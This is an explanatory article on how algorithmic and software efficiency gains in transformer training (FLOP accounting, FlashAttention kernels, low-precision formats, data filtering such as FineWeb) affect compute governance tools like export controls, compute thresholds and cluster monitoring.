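# Algorithmic efficiency gains in transformer training and what they mean for compute governance

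## What training a transformer costs and how governments use chips to control it

The transformer is the neural network design behind today's large language models. Training one takes an enormous amount of arithmetic, which developers run on thousands of specialized chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs). Researchers keep finding methods that reach the same result with less arithmetic, which the field calls algorithmic progress. *AI software progress*, a running collection of studies from the research institute Epoch AI, tracks how fast this happens and why.

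Governments have started to steer AI development by restricting who may buy chips or by attaching legal duties to models trained with a great deal of computing. This approach, called compute governance, rests on the assumption that a dangerous or strategically important model needs a lot of hardware. Algorithmic progress weakens that assumption.

### What the model computes

A language model works on tokens, short pieces of text from a fixed vocabulary. Llama 3, a family of models that Meta released in 2024, has a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens. Meta's paper *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports an average of 3.94 characters of English per token, up from 3.17 in the previous generation, so the same number of tokens covers about a quarter more text.

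Parameters are the numbers inside the model that training adjusts. During training, the model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss is its average error, and lower is better. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) reports loss in natural-log units, in which a loss of 2 means the model typically gave a probability of about 14% to the token that came next.

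A transformer is a stack of layers (126 in the largest Llama 3 model), each with two main parts. Attention moves information between tokens. It scores each token against every earlier token and blends in information from those with high scores, so the number of scores grows with the square of the text's length. The feed-forward part passes each token separately through large matrices of parameters. In the standard layout that Kaplan and colleagues describe, the feed-forward parts hold two thirds of the parameters and attention holds the rest.

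### Operations, chip-hours and memory

The unit of training compute is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as a single addition or multiplication. Kaplan and colleagues derived the rule of thumb that the field still uses. When a token passes forward through the model, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 FLOP. The backward pass, which works out how to change each parameter, costs about twice as much again. That makes 6 FLOP per parameter per token:

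training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

For a model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, roughly the middle member of the Llama 3 family, the rule gives 6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) ≈ 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. For the largest member, with 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens, it gives 3.79 × 10^25 FLOP, close to the 3.8 × 10^25 that Meta reports.

The rule mainly omits the computation of attention scores, which depends on text length and not on parameters. NVIDIA, which makes most of the chips in question, publishes an itemized count for the 405-billion-parameter model. For texts of 8,192 tokens, that count is 9% above the rule's figure. For texts of 131,072 tokens, the length Meta used in a later stage of training, the same formula gives more than twice the rule's figure per token.

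Training compute depends on the amount of training data as well as model size. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) introduced Chinchilla, which also had 70 billion parameters but was trained on only 1.4 trillion tokens, so its training took less than a tenth of the operations in the example above. Its ratio of 20 tokens per parameter is roughly the best use of a fixed amount of training compute. But as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses, that ratio minimizes only the training loss for a given amount of compute. Meta trained its smaller models for much longer because a small model trained on more text performs better than a compute-optimal model that takes the same compute to run.

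The cost of a training run depends on the speed of the chips as well as the number of operations. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (Pistillo, Van Arsdale et al., 2025) likens the number of FLOP to the distance a car has traveled. A chip's speed, in FLOP per second (FLOP/s), is then like the car's speed. NVIDIA's H100, a common yardstick for AI chips, has a peak of 989 trillion FLOP/s in the 16-bit number format BF16. No training run sustains the peak, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of main memory, which delivers 3.35 terabytes per second according to NVIDIA. In the time one byte takes to arrive, the chip could do about 295 operations.

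Utilization is the share of peak speed that a run achieves. Meta reports 38 to 43% for its largest model, on 8,192 to 16,384 H100s. At 40%, the 70-billion-parameter example needs

6.3 × 10^24 ÷ (0.40 × 989 × 10^12 × 3,600) ≈ 4.4 million chip-hours,

or about 18 days on 10,000 H100s. The true figure for such a model can be a good deal higher. The model card for Meta's *Llama 3.1 8B* and its sister models lists 7.0 million H100 hours for the 70-billion-parameter version, which works out to an average utilization of only 25% if the rule's operation count is right. Restarts probably account for some of the gap, as do training stages that the simple count omits. Faulty GPUs alone interrupted the training of the 405-billion-parameter model 148 times in Meta's log.

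Chip-hours can also fall while the operation count stays the same, so a regulator counting FLOP would not see the change. NVIDIA timed the 405-billion-parameter model on 576 H100s in two number formats. In the 16-bit format, utilization was 55% and training on a trillion tokens would take 98 days. In the 8-bit format, utilization was only 44%, but training would take 62 days because the chip's peak speed is twice as high at that precision.

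The third requirement is memory. Training has to store more than the parameters. *ZeRO* (2019), a paper on fitting large models into GPU memory, calculates that training with the common optimizer Adam takes 16 bytes per parameter. Two bytes go to the parameter, two to its gradient (the direction in which to change it), and twelve to a high-precision copy and the optimizer's running averages. *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (2026) still uses the same accounting. For 70 billion parameters the total is 1.12 terabytes, which would fill the memory of 14 H100s and leave no room for intermediate results. Those 14 chips could in principle hold the model, but at 40% utilization they would need 36 years to train it.

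The 405-billion-parameter model would fit on 81 H100s by the 16-byte rule, but NVIDIA's *Llama 3.1 405B 25.02 (DGXC Benchmarking)* lists a minimum of 576. The difference plausibly comes from storing intermediate results and from how the software divides the work among chips.

Some designs need much more memory than their operation count would suggest. A mixture-of-experts model contains many alternative feed-forward blocks but sends each token through only a few of them, so the 6 in the rule multiplies only the active parameters. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, applies the rule this way to Trinity Large, a model with 400 billion parameters, 13 billion of them active for each token. The table compares it with the models above, assuming 40% utilization for chip-hours and 16 bytes per parameter for memory.

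| Model | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | H100 hours | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla, 70 billion parameters | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10^23 | 0.4 million | 1.1 TB |
| Worked example, 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 | 4.4 million | 1.1 TB |
| Llama 3, 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 | 27 million | 6.5 TB |
| Trinity Large, 400 billion (13 billion active) | 17 trillion | 1.3 × 10^24 | 0.9 million | 6.4 TB |

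Trinity Large needs almost as much memory as the largest Llama model and about a thirtieth of the operations.

### Compute-equivalent gain

Researchers compare methods as different as a new optimizer and a cleaner dataset by how much compute each one saves. The compute-equivalent gain is the old method's training compute divided by the new method's, at equal performance. If the old method reaches some loss with 8 × 10^23 FLOP and the new one does so with 2 × 10^23, the gain is 4. A gain of 4 would reduce the 4.4 million chip-hours in the worked example to 1.1 million, provided utilization does not change.

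A small reduction in loss can be equivalent to a large increase in training compute. In the scaling law that Kaplan and colleagues fitted, doubling the compute lowers the loss by only about 3.4%. A new method that lowers the loss by that much without using more compute is therefore equivalent to doubling the compute.

The term "compute-equivalent gain" comes from Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), who used it in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* to measure improvements that developers make after the main training run, such as teaching a model to use a web browser. In their example, an enhanced model performs as well as an unenhanced one trained with five times the compute, so the gain is 5. They caution that a gain of 5 on one benchmark does not make an enhancement as useful overall as five times the compute, because more compute tends to improve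 performance on all tasks, while a tool such as a calculator helps only with arithmetic.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) expresses the gain from a new training method as a function f(C) instead of a single number. If the old method needs compute C to reach a given level of performance, the new one needs C/f(C). If f is constant, everyone who adopts the method saves the same proportion of compute. If f rises with C, the gain is scale-dependent. A test on a small model then understates the gain for the owner of a huge cluster, and a test on a huge model overstates it for a small laboratory.

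The measure counts only operations, so software that runs the same operations faster has a compute-equivalent gain of exactly 1, however many chip-hours it saves. The measure also fits poorly with work done after the main training run. Davidson and colleagues found that most of the enhancements they surveyed improved performance more than a fivefold increase in training compute would, typically for less than 1% of the original training cost. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, find that improvements increasingly come from this stage, though more compute in the initial training still improves models.

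### Why regulators look at chips

Training a model takes data, algorithms and computing power. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) argue in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that computing power is the easiest of the three to govern. Anyone can copy a dataset or a published method at almost no cost, whereas a chip is a physical object that its owner can withhold. Chips can also be counted. A developer can estimate a training run's FLOP before it starts, and an outsider may be able to check the figure afterwards.

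Frontier training also needs chips in large numbers. The 30.84 million H100 hours that Meta reports for its largest model equal 78 days on 16,384 chips, and a site of that size is hard to hide. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) puts the limit of reliable satellite detection at about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s, below which data centers start to look like other buildings.

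The supply chain for advanced chips is also concentrated. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the most advanced chips. TSMC of Taiwan fabricates almost all advanced logic chips and dominates the packaging of AI accelerators. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron are the only producers of high-bandwidth memory, the fast main memory that sits beside the processor. A government with influence over a handful of firms can therefore affect the whole world's supply.

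Detection is less complete in practice than the argument suggests. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Epoch AI used public sources to trace 15.7 million of them to an owning company, but located facilities holding only 15% of the total. It looked only for large sites, so a government with inspectors and intelligence services would do better. Even so, hundreds of thousands of chips, and possibly millions, have no known owner.

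Four instruments build on these properties:

- Export controls forbid or license the sale of advanced chips, and of the machines that make them, to particular countries. They limit the stock of hardware that developers there can accumulate, whatever those developers intend to train.
- Training-compute thresholds attach duties such as reporting or safety testing to any model whose training exceeds a set number of FLOP, as the European Union's AI Act does. Pistillo and colleagues regard them as a filter that picks out models for closer scrutiny and spares small companies and universities.
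- Monitoring of large clusters means that an authority knows where big groups of chips are and checks what they are doing, through chip registries, inspections or reports from cloud companies. In one scheme that Scher and Thiergart (2024) describe in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a data center accounts for its chip-hours and shows that too few remain unexplained for a forbidden training run.
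- Caps on compute set a ceiling that nobody may exceed, either on the FLOP of a single run or on the hardware itself. They remain proposals, among them a physical version in Sastry and colleagues that restricts the connections between chips.

Proponents of these instruments acknowledge this problem. Sastry and colleagues list algorithmic progress among the limits on what compute governance can do, and Scher and Thiergart count it among the core difficulties of verification. Pistillo and colleagues want every threshold to come with a procedure for updating it.

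In the worked example, the 70-billion-parameter run takes 18 days on 10,000 H100s, a cluster at the limit of what satellites can reliably detect. With a compute-equivalent gain of 10, 1,000 chips would finish the same run in the same time, in a building that draws about a megawatt. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that finding hidden chips is the first task to become intractable as compute requirements shrink. They expect that tracking newly made chips and supervising known facilities will still work at lower thresholds, but at rising expense. Their analysis covers only technical feasibility and excludes consumer GPUs, which matter more as requirements fall.

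An efficiency gain can weaken one policy instrument without weakening another. Faster software lets a developer under export controls get more training out of the chips it already has, but it doesn't help bring a model under a FLOP threshold. Better data can do both, since it lowers the number of operations that a given capability requires. The companies with the largest clusters can use the same methods and put the saved compute toward a stronger model. If the same capability needs less hardware each year, what hardware controls still achieve, and for how long, depends first on how large the gains are and whether a developer with a thousand chips benefits as fully as one with a hundred thousand.

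## Operation counts and timing tests: fused attention kernels

Fused attention kernels make training cheaper because chips finish roughly the same number of operations in less time. A kernel is a program that runs on a GPU, and a fused kernel does several steps in one pass without writing intermediate results to the GPU's main memory. The best-known family, FlashAttention, has had four versions since 2022, each with published timings. These timings show fairly precisely how much faster a given chip can run with better software.

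### Why standard attention moves so much data

Attention gives each token three vectors, a query, a key and a value. Each is d numbers long, where d is usually 64 or 128. For a text of N tokens, stacking these vectors gives three matrices Q, K and V, with N rows and d columns each. The computation then has three steps:

- Scores: S = QKᵀ / √d, an N × N matrix with one score for every pair of tokens.
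- Softmax: P = softmax(S). In each row, this raises e to the power of every score and divides by the row's total, so that the resulting weights add up to 1.
- Weighted sum: O = PV, which has N rows and d columns again.

Each layer runs this computation many times in parallel, in units called heads.

A straightforward implementation of attention uses one kernel per step. The first writes the score matrix S to main memory, the second reads S and writes the attention weights P, and the third reads P. With 8,192 tokens, d = 128 and 16-bit numbers, S and P each take about 134 MB per head, while the output takes about 2 MB. Writing and reading both matrices moves about 540 MB, which takes an H100 160 microseconds. The same chip could do the two matrix multiplications, which total 4N²d ≈ 34 billion operations, in 35 microseconds.

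The backward pass uses P again, so the standard method also has to store it. In a model with 32 layers of 16 heads each, storing P for a single text of 8,192 tokens takes 69 GB, most of an H100's memory.

### FlashAttention block by block

In *FlashAttention*, Dao, Fu and colleagues (2022) introduced a kernel that never writes S and P to main memory. It computes attention in pieces small enough to fit in on-chip memory. On the A100, the GPU they used, on-chip memory delivers about 19 terabytes per second, roughly ten times as much as main memory, but each of the chip's 108 processors has only 192 kilobytes of it.

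Cutting a matrix multiplication into pieces is easy. Softmax is harder, because every weight depends on the total of its whole row, and the kernel never holds a whole row at once. The solution is to keep two running numbers per row, the highest score so far (m) and the sum of exponentials so far (ℓ), and to correct the earlier results whenever m changes. In the slightly simpler form that Dao (2023) gave it in *FlashAttention-2*, the kernel proceeds as follows:

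1. It loads a block of queries, typically 64 or 128 rows. It sets m to minus infinity, and ℓ and the output O to zero.
2. It loads a block of keys and values and computes the scores for that block alone.
3. It sets m′ to the larger of m and the block's highest score, and multiplies ℓ and O by e^(m − m′). Then it adds e^(s − m′) to ℓ for each new score s, and adds the same number times the matching value vector to O.
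4. It discards the scores, replaces m with m′, and goes back to step 2 until no keys are left.
5. It divides O by ℓ and writes the result to main memory.

Take a query with the scores 1, 3, 5 and 2, in two blocks of two. After the first block, m is 3 and ℓ is e^(−2) + e^0 ≈ 1.135. The second block raises m to 5. The kernel multiplies the old sum by e^(−2), which gives 0.154, and adds e^0 + e^(−3) ≈ 1.050. The total of about 1.203 is what a single pass over all four scores would give. (Subtracting the maximum only serves to keep the exponentials from overflowing.)

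The method is therefore mathematically exact, but each correction in step 3 adds a small rounding error. In *Is Flash Attention Stable?*, Golden, Hsia and colleagues (2024) measured about ten times as much numerical deviation in Flash Attention as in standard attention when both used BF16, the usual 16-bit format. When they trained a text-to-image model with each method, the two sets of weights diverged no faster than in two runs with different random starting values, and 2 to 5 times less than when they lowered the training precision. It is still not known whether such deviations contribute to the sudden jumps in loss that interrupt large training runs.

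For the backward pass, the kernel stores the output and one or two numbers per row, and recomputes the scores block by block. In the 8,192-token example, one 32-bit number per row takes 33 KB per head, compared with 134 MB for P. Memory use therefore grows in proportion to N rather than N².

Dao and colleagues also worked out how much data has to move. Standard attention needs Θ(Nd + N²) reads and writes of main memory, and FlashAttention needs Θ(N²d²/M), where N is the number of tokens, d is the length of a query, key or value vector, and M is how many numbers fit in on-chip memory. Θ means that the formula describes growth without constant factors. In FlashAttention, a block that fills the on-chip memory holds about M/d rows, so a matrix of N rows makes about Nd/M blocks. For each block, the kernel has to stream the other matrices past it, moving about Nd numbers, so the total is about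 N²d²/M.

The traffic still grows with the square of the text's length, but with a smaller factor, d²/M. If M is 50,000 (100 kilobytes of 16-bit numbers), traffic falls by a factor of about 12 for d = 64 and about 3 for d = 128, ignoring constant factors. The paper also proves that no exact method can beat this growth rate at every size of on-chip memory, so later versions had to look for most of their gains elsewhere.

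### More operations in less time

The operation count does not fall. The forward pass does the same two matrix multiplications as before. The backward pass does five where the standard method does four, because it has to compute the scores again. Dao and colleagues measured both methods on the attention layer of a GPT-2 model with texts of 1,024 tokens:

| | Standard attention | FlashAttention |
|---|---|---|
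| Operations (billions) | 66.6 | 75.2 |
| Main-memory traffic (GB) | 40.3 | 4.4 |
| Time (milliseconds) | 41.7 | 7.3 |

The fused kernel did 13% more operations in less than a fifth of the time.

Developers usually leave even that increase out of their reported training compute. For a text of N tokens, the formula that Dao and many others use is 6 × N × parameters + 12 × layers × hidden dimension × N², where the hidden dimension is the width of the vectors that pass between layers. The second term covers attention. It counts the backward pass as exactly twice the operations of the forward pass and leaves out recomputation. A developer who switches to FlashAttention therefore reports the same number of FLOP but pays for fewer chip-hours.

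A method can also cut operations without speeding up training nearly as much. Before 2022, many researchers tried to speed up attention by approximating it, which can make the number of operations grow roughly in proportion to the length of the text instead of with its square. On a benchmark with texts of 1,000 to 4,000 tokens, two such methods, Performer and Reformer, trained 1.8 and 1.3 times as fast as standard attention, while FlashAttention, which computes attention exactly, trained 2.4 times as fast. A third approximation, Linformer, trained 2.5 times as fast, but its average accuracy was almost five points lower than FlashAttention's. The approximations lost much of the benefit of fewer operations to memory traffic.

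Fused attention has long been standard, but the whole-model speed-ups measured in 2022 still show how much the result depends on the baseline. On eight A100s, training GPT-2 small to the same quality took 9.5 days with the widely used HuggingFace implementation, 4.7 days with NVIDIA's Megatron-LM and 2.7 days with FlashAttention. The speed-up was therefore 3.5 times over HuggingFace and 1.7 times over Megatron-LM. For BERT-large, which reads texts of only 512 tokens, the baseline was NVIDIA's own record-setting code, and the training time fell from 20.0 to 17.4 minutes.

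Developers can also use the savings to train a better model. GPT-2 small trained on texts four times as long was still 30% faster to train than it was in Megatron-LM at the original length, and it predicted text slightly better.

### Versions 2 and 3

The first version of FlashAttention used only 25 to 40% of the A100's peak speed. GPUs have special circuits for matrix multiplication, called tensor cores, and on an A100 an operation that runs outside them takes 16 times as long. For FlashAttention-2, Dao removed some of these slower operations, for instance by leaving the division to the end. He also split each long text across many processors. In the first version, one processor handled a whole attention head, so others sat idle when a batch contained only a few long texts. FlashAttention-2 was about twice as fast and reached 50 to 73% of peak speed.

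FlashAttention-2 reached only 35% of peak speed on the H100, the next chip. In *FlashAttention-3*, Shah, Bikshandi and colleagues (2024) rewrote the kernel so that the H100 moves data, multiplies matrices and computes softmax at the same time. The new kernel was 1.5 to 2.0 times faster and reached 740 trillion FLOP/s, or 75% of peak.

### FlashAttention-4

The fourth version is for Blackwell, the chip generation after the H100's. The tensor cores of the B200, a Blackwell chip, run at 2.25 quadrillion FLOP/s in 16-bit formats, more than twice as fast as the H100's. But each processor still computes only 16 exponentials per clock cycle, and its on-chip memory still delivers 128 bytes per cycle.

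*FlashAttention-4* (Zadouri, Hoehnerbach and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many cycles the forward pass of attention takes on a B200. For a block of 128 queries and 128 keys with d = 128, the tensor cores perform 4 × 128³ operations at 8,192 per cycle, which takes 1,024 cycles. The block also needs 128² exponentials, which at 16 per cycle take 1,024 cycles too. An H100 performs half as many tensor-core operations per cycle, so the multiplications would take 2,048 cycles, twice as long as the exponentials. On a B200, faster multiplication would gain nothing unless the exponentials also sped up.

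The backward pass has a different bottleneck. Its table of cycles per block looks like this:

| Cycles on a B200 | Forward | Backward | Backward with paired processors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix multiplication | 1,024 | 2,560 | 2,560 |
| Exponentials | 1,024 | 1,024 | 1,024 |
| On-chip memory traffic | 768 | 3,328 | 2,688 |

On-chip memory traffic in the backward pass takes 30% longer than the multiplications. Blackwell lets two neighboring processors work on one multiplication, so each loads only half of a shared operand. With this pairing, the memory traffic takes 5% longer than the multiplications.

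In the forward pass, the new kernel computes 10 to 25% of the exponentials with a polynomial on general-purpose arithmetic units. The polynomial matches the hardware's result to within one 16-bit rounding step on 99% of inputs. The kernel also skips the correction in step 3 unless it would exceed a factor of 256, because the final division gives the right answer either way.

In the forward pass, the resulting kernel was 1.1 to 1.3 times as fast as version 9.13 of cuDNN, NVIDIA's library, and 2.1 to 2.7 times as fast as a kernel in Triton, a language that makes GPU programs easier to write. Its top speed was 1,613 trillion FLOP/s, 71% of the GPU's peak. Zadouri and colleagues worked with the cuDNN team to build their techniques into the library, and report that newer versions are about as fast as their kernel.

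Utilization in everyday training is lower than 71%. Pretraining data consists of documents of different lengths, packed end to end. *FLAMIA* (Velikonivtsev, Koltakov and Kuznedelev, 2026) timed FlashAttention-4's combined forward and backward passes on such batches and measured 466 to 907 trillion FLOP/s on a B200, or 21 to 40% of peak, with the lowest rates for short documents.

Improvements on FlashAttention-4 are modest so far. Stashuk, Yu and Shah (2026) report in *Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling* that their kernel was 7.3% faster on average across their own test cases. It was 1.5% slower in the forward pass with a causal mask, which language models use in training to stop tokens from attending to later ones.

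### From a faster kernel to a faster training run

Attention is only part of a training step. If it takes a share f of the time and a new kernel makes it s times faster, the whole step becomes

1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

times faster. With attention at 30% of the step, a kernel that triples its speed gives 1 / (0.7 + 0.1) = 1.25. An infinitely fast kernel would give 1.43. FlashAttention-4's best lead over cuDNN, a factor of 1.3, would make the step about 7% faster.

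Dao measured the training speed of whole models on eight A100s, in trillion FLOP/s per GPU:

| Model and text length | No fused kernel | Version 1 | Version 2 | Gain from 1 to 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion parameters, 2k tokens | 142 | 189 | 196 | 1.04× |
| 1.3 billion parameters, 8k tokens | 72 | 170 | 220 | 1.29× |
| 2.7 billion parameters, 2k tokens | 149 | 189 | 205 | 1.08× |
| 2.7 billion parameters, 8k tokens | 80 | 175 | 225 | 1.29× |

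The kernel itself had become about twice as fast. If it was exactly twice as fast, attention had previously taken about 7% of the smaller model's training step time at 2k tokens and 45% at 8k.

Attention's share of the operations depends on the size of the model as well as the length of the text. In the formula above, the ratio of attention operations to all others is roughly N/(6h) for a standard transformer, where h is the hidden dimension. At 8,192 tokens, this ratio is about 67% for a model with 1.3 billion parameters and a hidden dimension of about 2,048, but about 8% for the 405-billion-parameter Llama model, which has a hidden dimension of 16,384. A better attention kernel therefore helps most with small models and long texts, and helps little during most of a very large model's training.

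A chip's peak speed limits how much faster software can make a training run. Plain matrix multiplications, which suit a GPU best, reach 80 to 90% of peak according to Dao. Meta's largest Llama run reached about 40%, so software that matched those rates could have made it 2 to 2.25 times faster on the same chips. Some of that gap comes from communication between thousands of GPUs, which a faster attention kernel doesn't reduce. Dao's best small-model run already reached 72%, so better software could have made it perhaps 1.25 times faster. Methods that reduce the number of operations have no comparable ceiling. Running closer to peak speed on a given chip is a one-time gain, and most large developers have already made much of it.

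### Lower precision

A smaller number format raises a chip's peak speed without changing the operation count. Blackwell's tensor cores multiply 8-bit numbers (FP8) at twice the 16-bit rate and 4-bit numbers (FP4) at four times the 16-bit rate.

An FP4 number can take only 15 values, so a group of them has to share a scaling factor. NVIDIA's *Pushing Intelligence to 4-bit* describes the two main formats. In MXFP4, 32 numbers share a power-of-two factor. In NVFP4, 16 numbers share a finer 8-bit factor, so each number takes about 4.5 bits once its share of the factor is included. Training recipes use these formats for the large matrix multiplications and keep other parts in higher precision.

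Measured speed-ups are well below the factors of two and four. In NVIDIA's timings of the 405-billion-parameter Llama model, training in 8-bit was 1.6 times as fast as in 16-bit. For 4-bit training on a B200, *Quartet II* (2026) reports 1.48 times the 16-bit speed with 3.3 billion parameters and 1.68 times with 11 billion. On a single RTX 5090, a consumer card, a 1.1-billion-parameter model trained 1.85 times as fast in 4-bit as in 16-bit, at 52,000 tokens per second instead of 28,000. The 16-bit version already ran at 92% of the card's peak, so better kernels alone could have added little. After the switch to FP4, about 60% of the time went to operations that the 4-bit recipe does not change.

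*UE5M3 FP4 Block Scaling for Stable Language Model Pretraining* (2026) reports a 21% speed-up for an 8-billion-parameter model when every eligible layer runs in 4-bit precision (FP4) and training skips a transform that spreads out extreme values before rounding. The test timed only the forward and backward passes on one GPU, without the optimizer or communication between chips, so the gain for a full run would be smaller.

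Lower precision also makes the model slightly worse, whereas a fused 16-bit kernel does not. *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) reports a final training loss about 1.5% above the 16-bit run with NVFP4 and about 2.5% above it with MXFP4. Under the scaling law of Kaplan and colleagues, doubling the compute lowers the loss by only 3.4%, so a loss 1.5% too high wastes about a quarter of the training compute. A run that is 1.6 times faster but ends with a 1.5% higher loss would therefore be only 1.2 times as efficient overall.

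The same conversion can reverse a ranking. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) compares several 4-bit recipes by speed and final loss. The last column below shows the speed multiplied by the share of compute that remains after the conversion.

| Recipe | Tokens per second per GPU | Loss above 16-bit | Speed adjusted for loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVFP4, last four blocks in 16-bit | 27,100 | 0.87% | 22,800 |
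| NVFP4 in NVIDIA's standard library | 27,600 | 1.34% | 21,100 |
| Custom NVFP4 | 32,500 | 2.69% | 19,100 |

After the adjustment, the fastest recipe ranks last. The adjustment is rough, because the scaling law comes from older models and the recipes also differed in implementation and batch layout. Still, a speed-up in tokens per second is of little use for judging 4-bit training unless the loss is also reported.

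Small technical choices in a training recipe have large effects. In the same paper, adding the value-spreading transform to an MXFP4 recipe kept 98% of its speed and cut the excess loss from 6.5% to 2.1%. But short tests can't reliably identify the best recipe. *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens and found that the recipes' ranking settled only late in the run. Short tests revealed outright instability but not a slow loss of accuracy.

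Attention has gained less from low precision than the other layers. The 8-bit training kernel in *FLAMIA* is only 1.10 to 1.40 times as fast as the best alternative on a B200, because computing exponentials and converting numbers to the smaller format offset much of the advantage. A version with 4-bit numbers throughout was slower than the 8-bit one, since conversion alone took about half of its backward pass. Velikonivtsev and colleagues also trained a 1-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens with each kernel. The loss was 2.392 in 16-bit, 2.397 in 8-bit and 2.406 with a mix of 4-bit and 8-bit. If attention takes 30% of a step, the 8-bit kernel makes training 3 to 9% faster, but its higher loss is equivalent to losing about 4% of the compute by the conversion above. The 0.005 difference in loss may be noise, but the net gain is small either way.

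Their paper also shows how such a kernel can look better than it is. When neighboring tokens share a scaling factor, a large value in a later token changes how the kernel rounds an earlier one, so information about later tokens leaks into earlier ones. In a small test model, training with a leaking 4-bit kernel gave a loss of 0.811 to 0.827, which looked better than the 0.852 from 16-bit training. When the same models were run with exact attention, their loss was 0.888 to 0.940. A model trained without the leak had a loss of 0.862.

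### A new kernel for each chip

Engineers write these kernels for particular chips, and their speed does not carry over to others. FlashAttention-2 reached up to 73% of peak speed on the A100 and 35% on the H100. FlashAttention-3 does not run on the B200, because Blackwell dropped the instructions it depends on. *MpFA* (2026) notes that even within the Blackwell generation, kernels for consumer cards cannot fully exploit the data-center chips, which move data differently. The B300, a later Blackwell chip, does 4-bit multiplications 1.5 times as fast as its predecessor. But *Hardware-Aware FP4 FlashAttention-4* (2026) reports that in a test with long texts, the attention kernel ran at 2,945 trillion FLOP/s on the B300 and 2,998 on the older chip.

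A new chip therefore reaches its full performance only after someone rewrites the software for it. The FlashAttention-3 and FlashAttention-4 papers each appeared about two years after NVIDIA announced the chip they targeted, though NVIDIA's own library provided some of the missing performance in the meantime. Low-precision training depends more strictly on hardware. NVFP4 needs Blackwell chips, so a developer with only older chips cannot get its speed through software. A later section discusses why this matters for export controls.

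Rewriting kernels is getting easier, however. The first FlashAttention required low-level code, and its creators said each new variant took significant engineering effort. Zadouri and colleagues wrote version 4 entirely in a Python-based language and released the code openly. A forward kernel now compiles in 2.5 seconds instead of 55. According to Colfax Research's *FlexAttention + FlashAttention-4*, the popular PyTorch framework can now generate customized versions for both Hopper (the H100's generation) and Blackwell. These run 1.2 to 3.2 times as fast as PyTorch's earlier Triton kernels on workloads where arithmetic is the bottleneck.

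*Ask, Don't Equip* (2026) describes AI coding agents that optimized attention kernels for both GPU generations. On one set of very short tasks, the agents' Blackwell kernel appeared to be 2.0 times as fast as FlashAttention-4. Most of the difference came from the time FlashAttention-4's Python code takes to start a kernel, and the kernels themselves ran at about the same speed. Each kernel runs for longer in training, so little of the speedup would remain there.

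## Controlled training runs: choosing the data

Better training data, unlike a faster kernel, lowers the number of operations needed to reach a given level of performance. Researchers measure its compute-equivalent gain by training models that differ only in their training text. The measured gains range from below 1 to almost 18, depending on the data filter, the test and the amount of compute.

### From a web crawl to a training set

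Most training text comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web snapshots dating back to 2007. Much of the archive is menus, advertisements, lists of keywords and copies of other pages. In *The FineWeb Datasets*, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) describe how they turned 96 of these snapshots into an open dataset called FineWeb. They tested their choices at each stage by training small models on different versions of the data.

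A program first extracts the text from each page, then applies simple rules to drop sites on a blocklist, text that isn't in English and pages that repeat themselves too much. To find further rules, Penedo and colleagues computed more than 50 statistics on a good and a bad set of pages and looked for values that were typical of the bad ones. The three most useful of the resulting rules discard a page if no more than 12% of its lines end in punctuation, if at least 10% of its characters are in duplicated lines, or if at least 67% of its lines are shorter than 30 characters. Together they removed about 22% of the tokens and raised the average test score by about 1%.

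Removing duplicates is harder, because copies are rarely identical and no one can compare billions of pages pair by pair. The usual solution, MinHash, cuts each page into overlapping runs of five words. A hash function turns every run into a number, and the smallest number becomes the page's fingerprint. The chance that two pages have the same fingerprint equals their similarity s, which is the number of runs they share divided by the number of distinct runs in both. FineWeb uses 112 hash functions in 14 groups of eight, and treats two pages as duplicates if all eight fingerprints match in any group. The probability of that is

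1 − (1 − s^8)^14,

which is 5% for pages that are 50% similar, 77% at 75% and over 99.9% at 90%.

More deduplication isn't always better. When Penedo and colleagues removed duplicates across all 96 snapshots, starting with the newest, only 4 trillion tokens remained and the models hardly improved. In a snapshot from 2013, the surviving tenth of the text was worse training material than the text they removed. Good pages tend to stay online and reappear in later snapshots, so the text left from 2013 was largely advertising and badly formatted text. Removing duplicates only within each snapshot worked better.

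| Stage of FineWeb | Tokens left |
|---|---|
| Text extraction and basic rules | 36 trillion |
| Duplicates removed within each snapshot | 20 trillion |
| Further rules | 15 trillion |
| Classifier for educational value (FineWeb-Edu) | 1.3 trillion |

### Scoring pages with a classifier

The last stage in the table removes about 91% of the tokens that reach it, a far larger share than the stages before it. To build FineWeb-Edu, Penedo and colleagues had a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model grade 460,000 pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. They asked it to think of grade-school and middle-school pupils, so that it would not simply favor research abstracts. A much smaller classifier learned to imitate the grades, scored all of FineWeb and kept pages with a grade of 3 or more. (Learning from a larger model's judgments is related to distillation, which a later section covers.)

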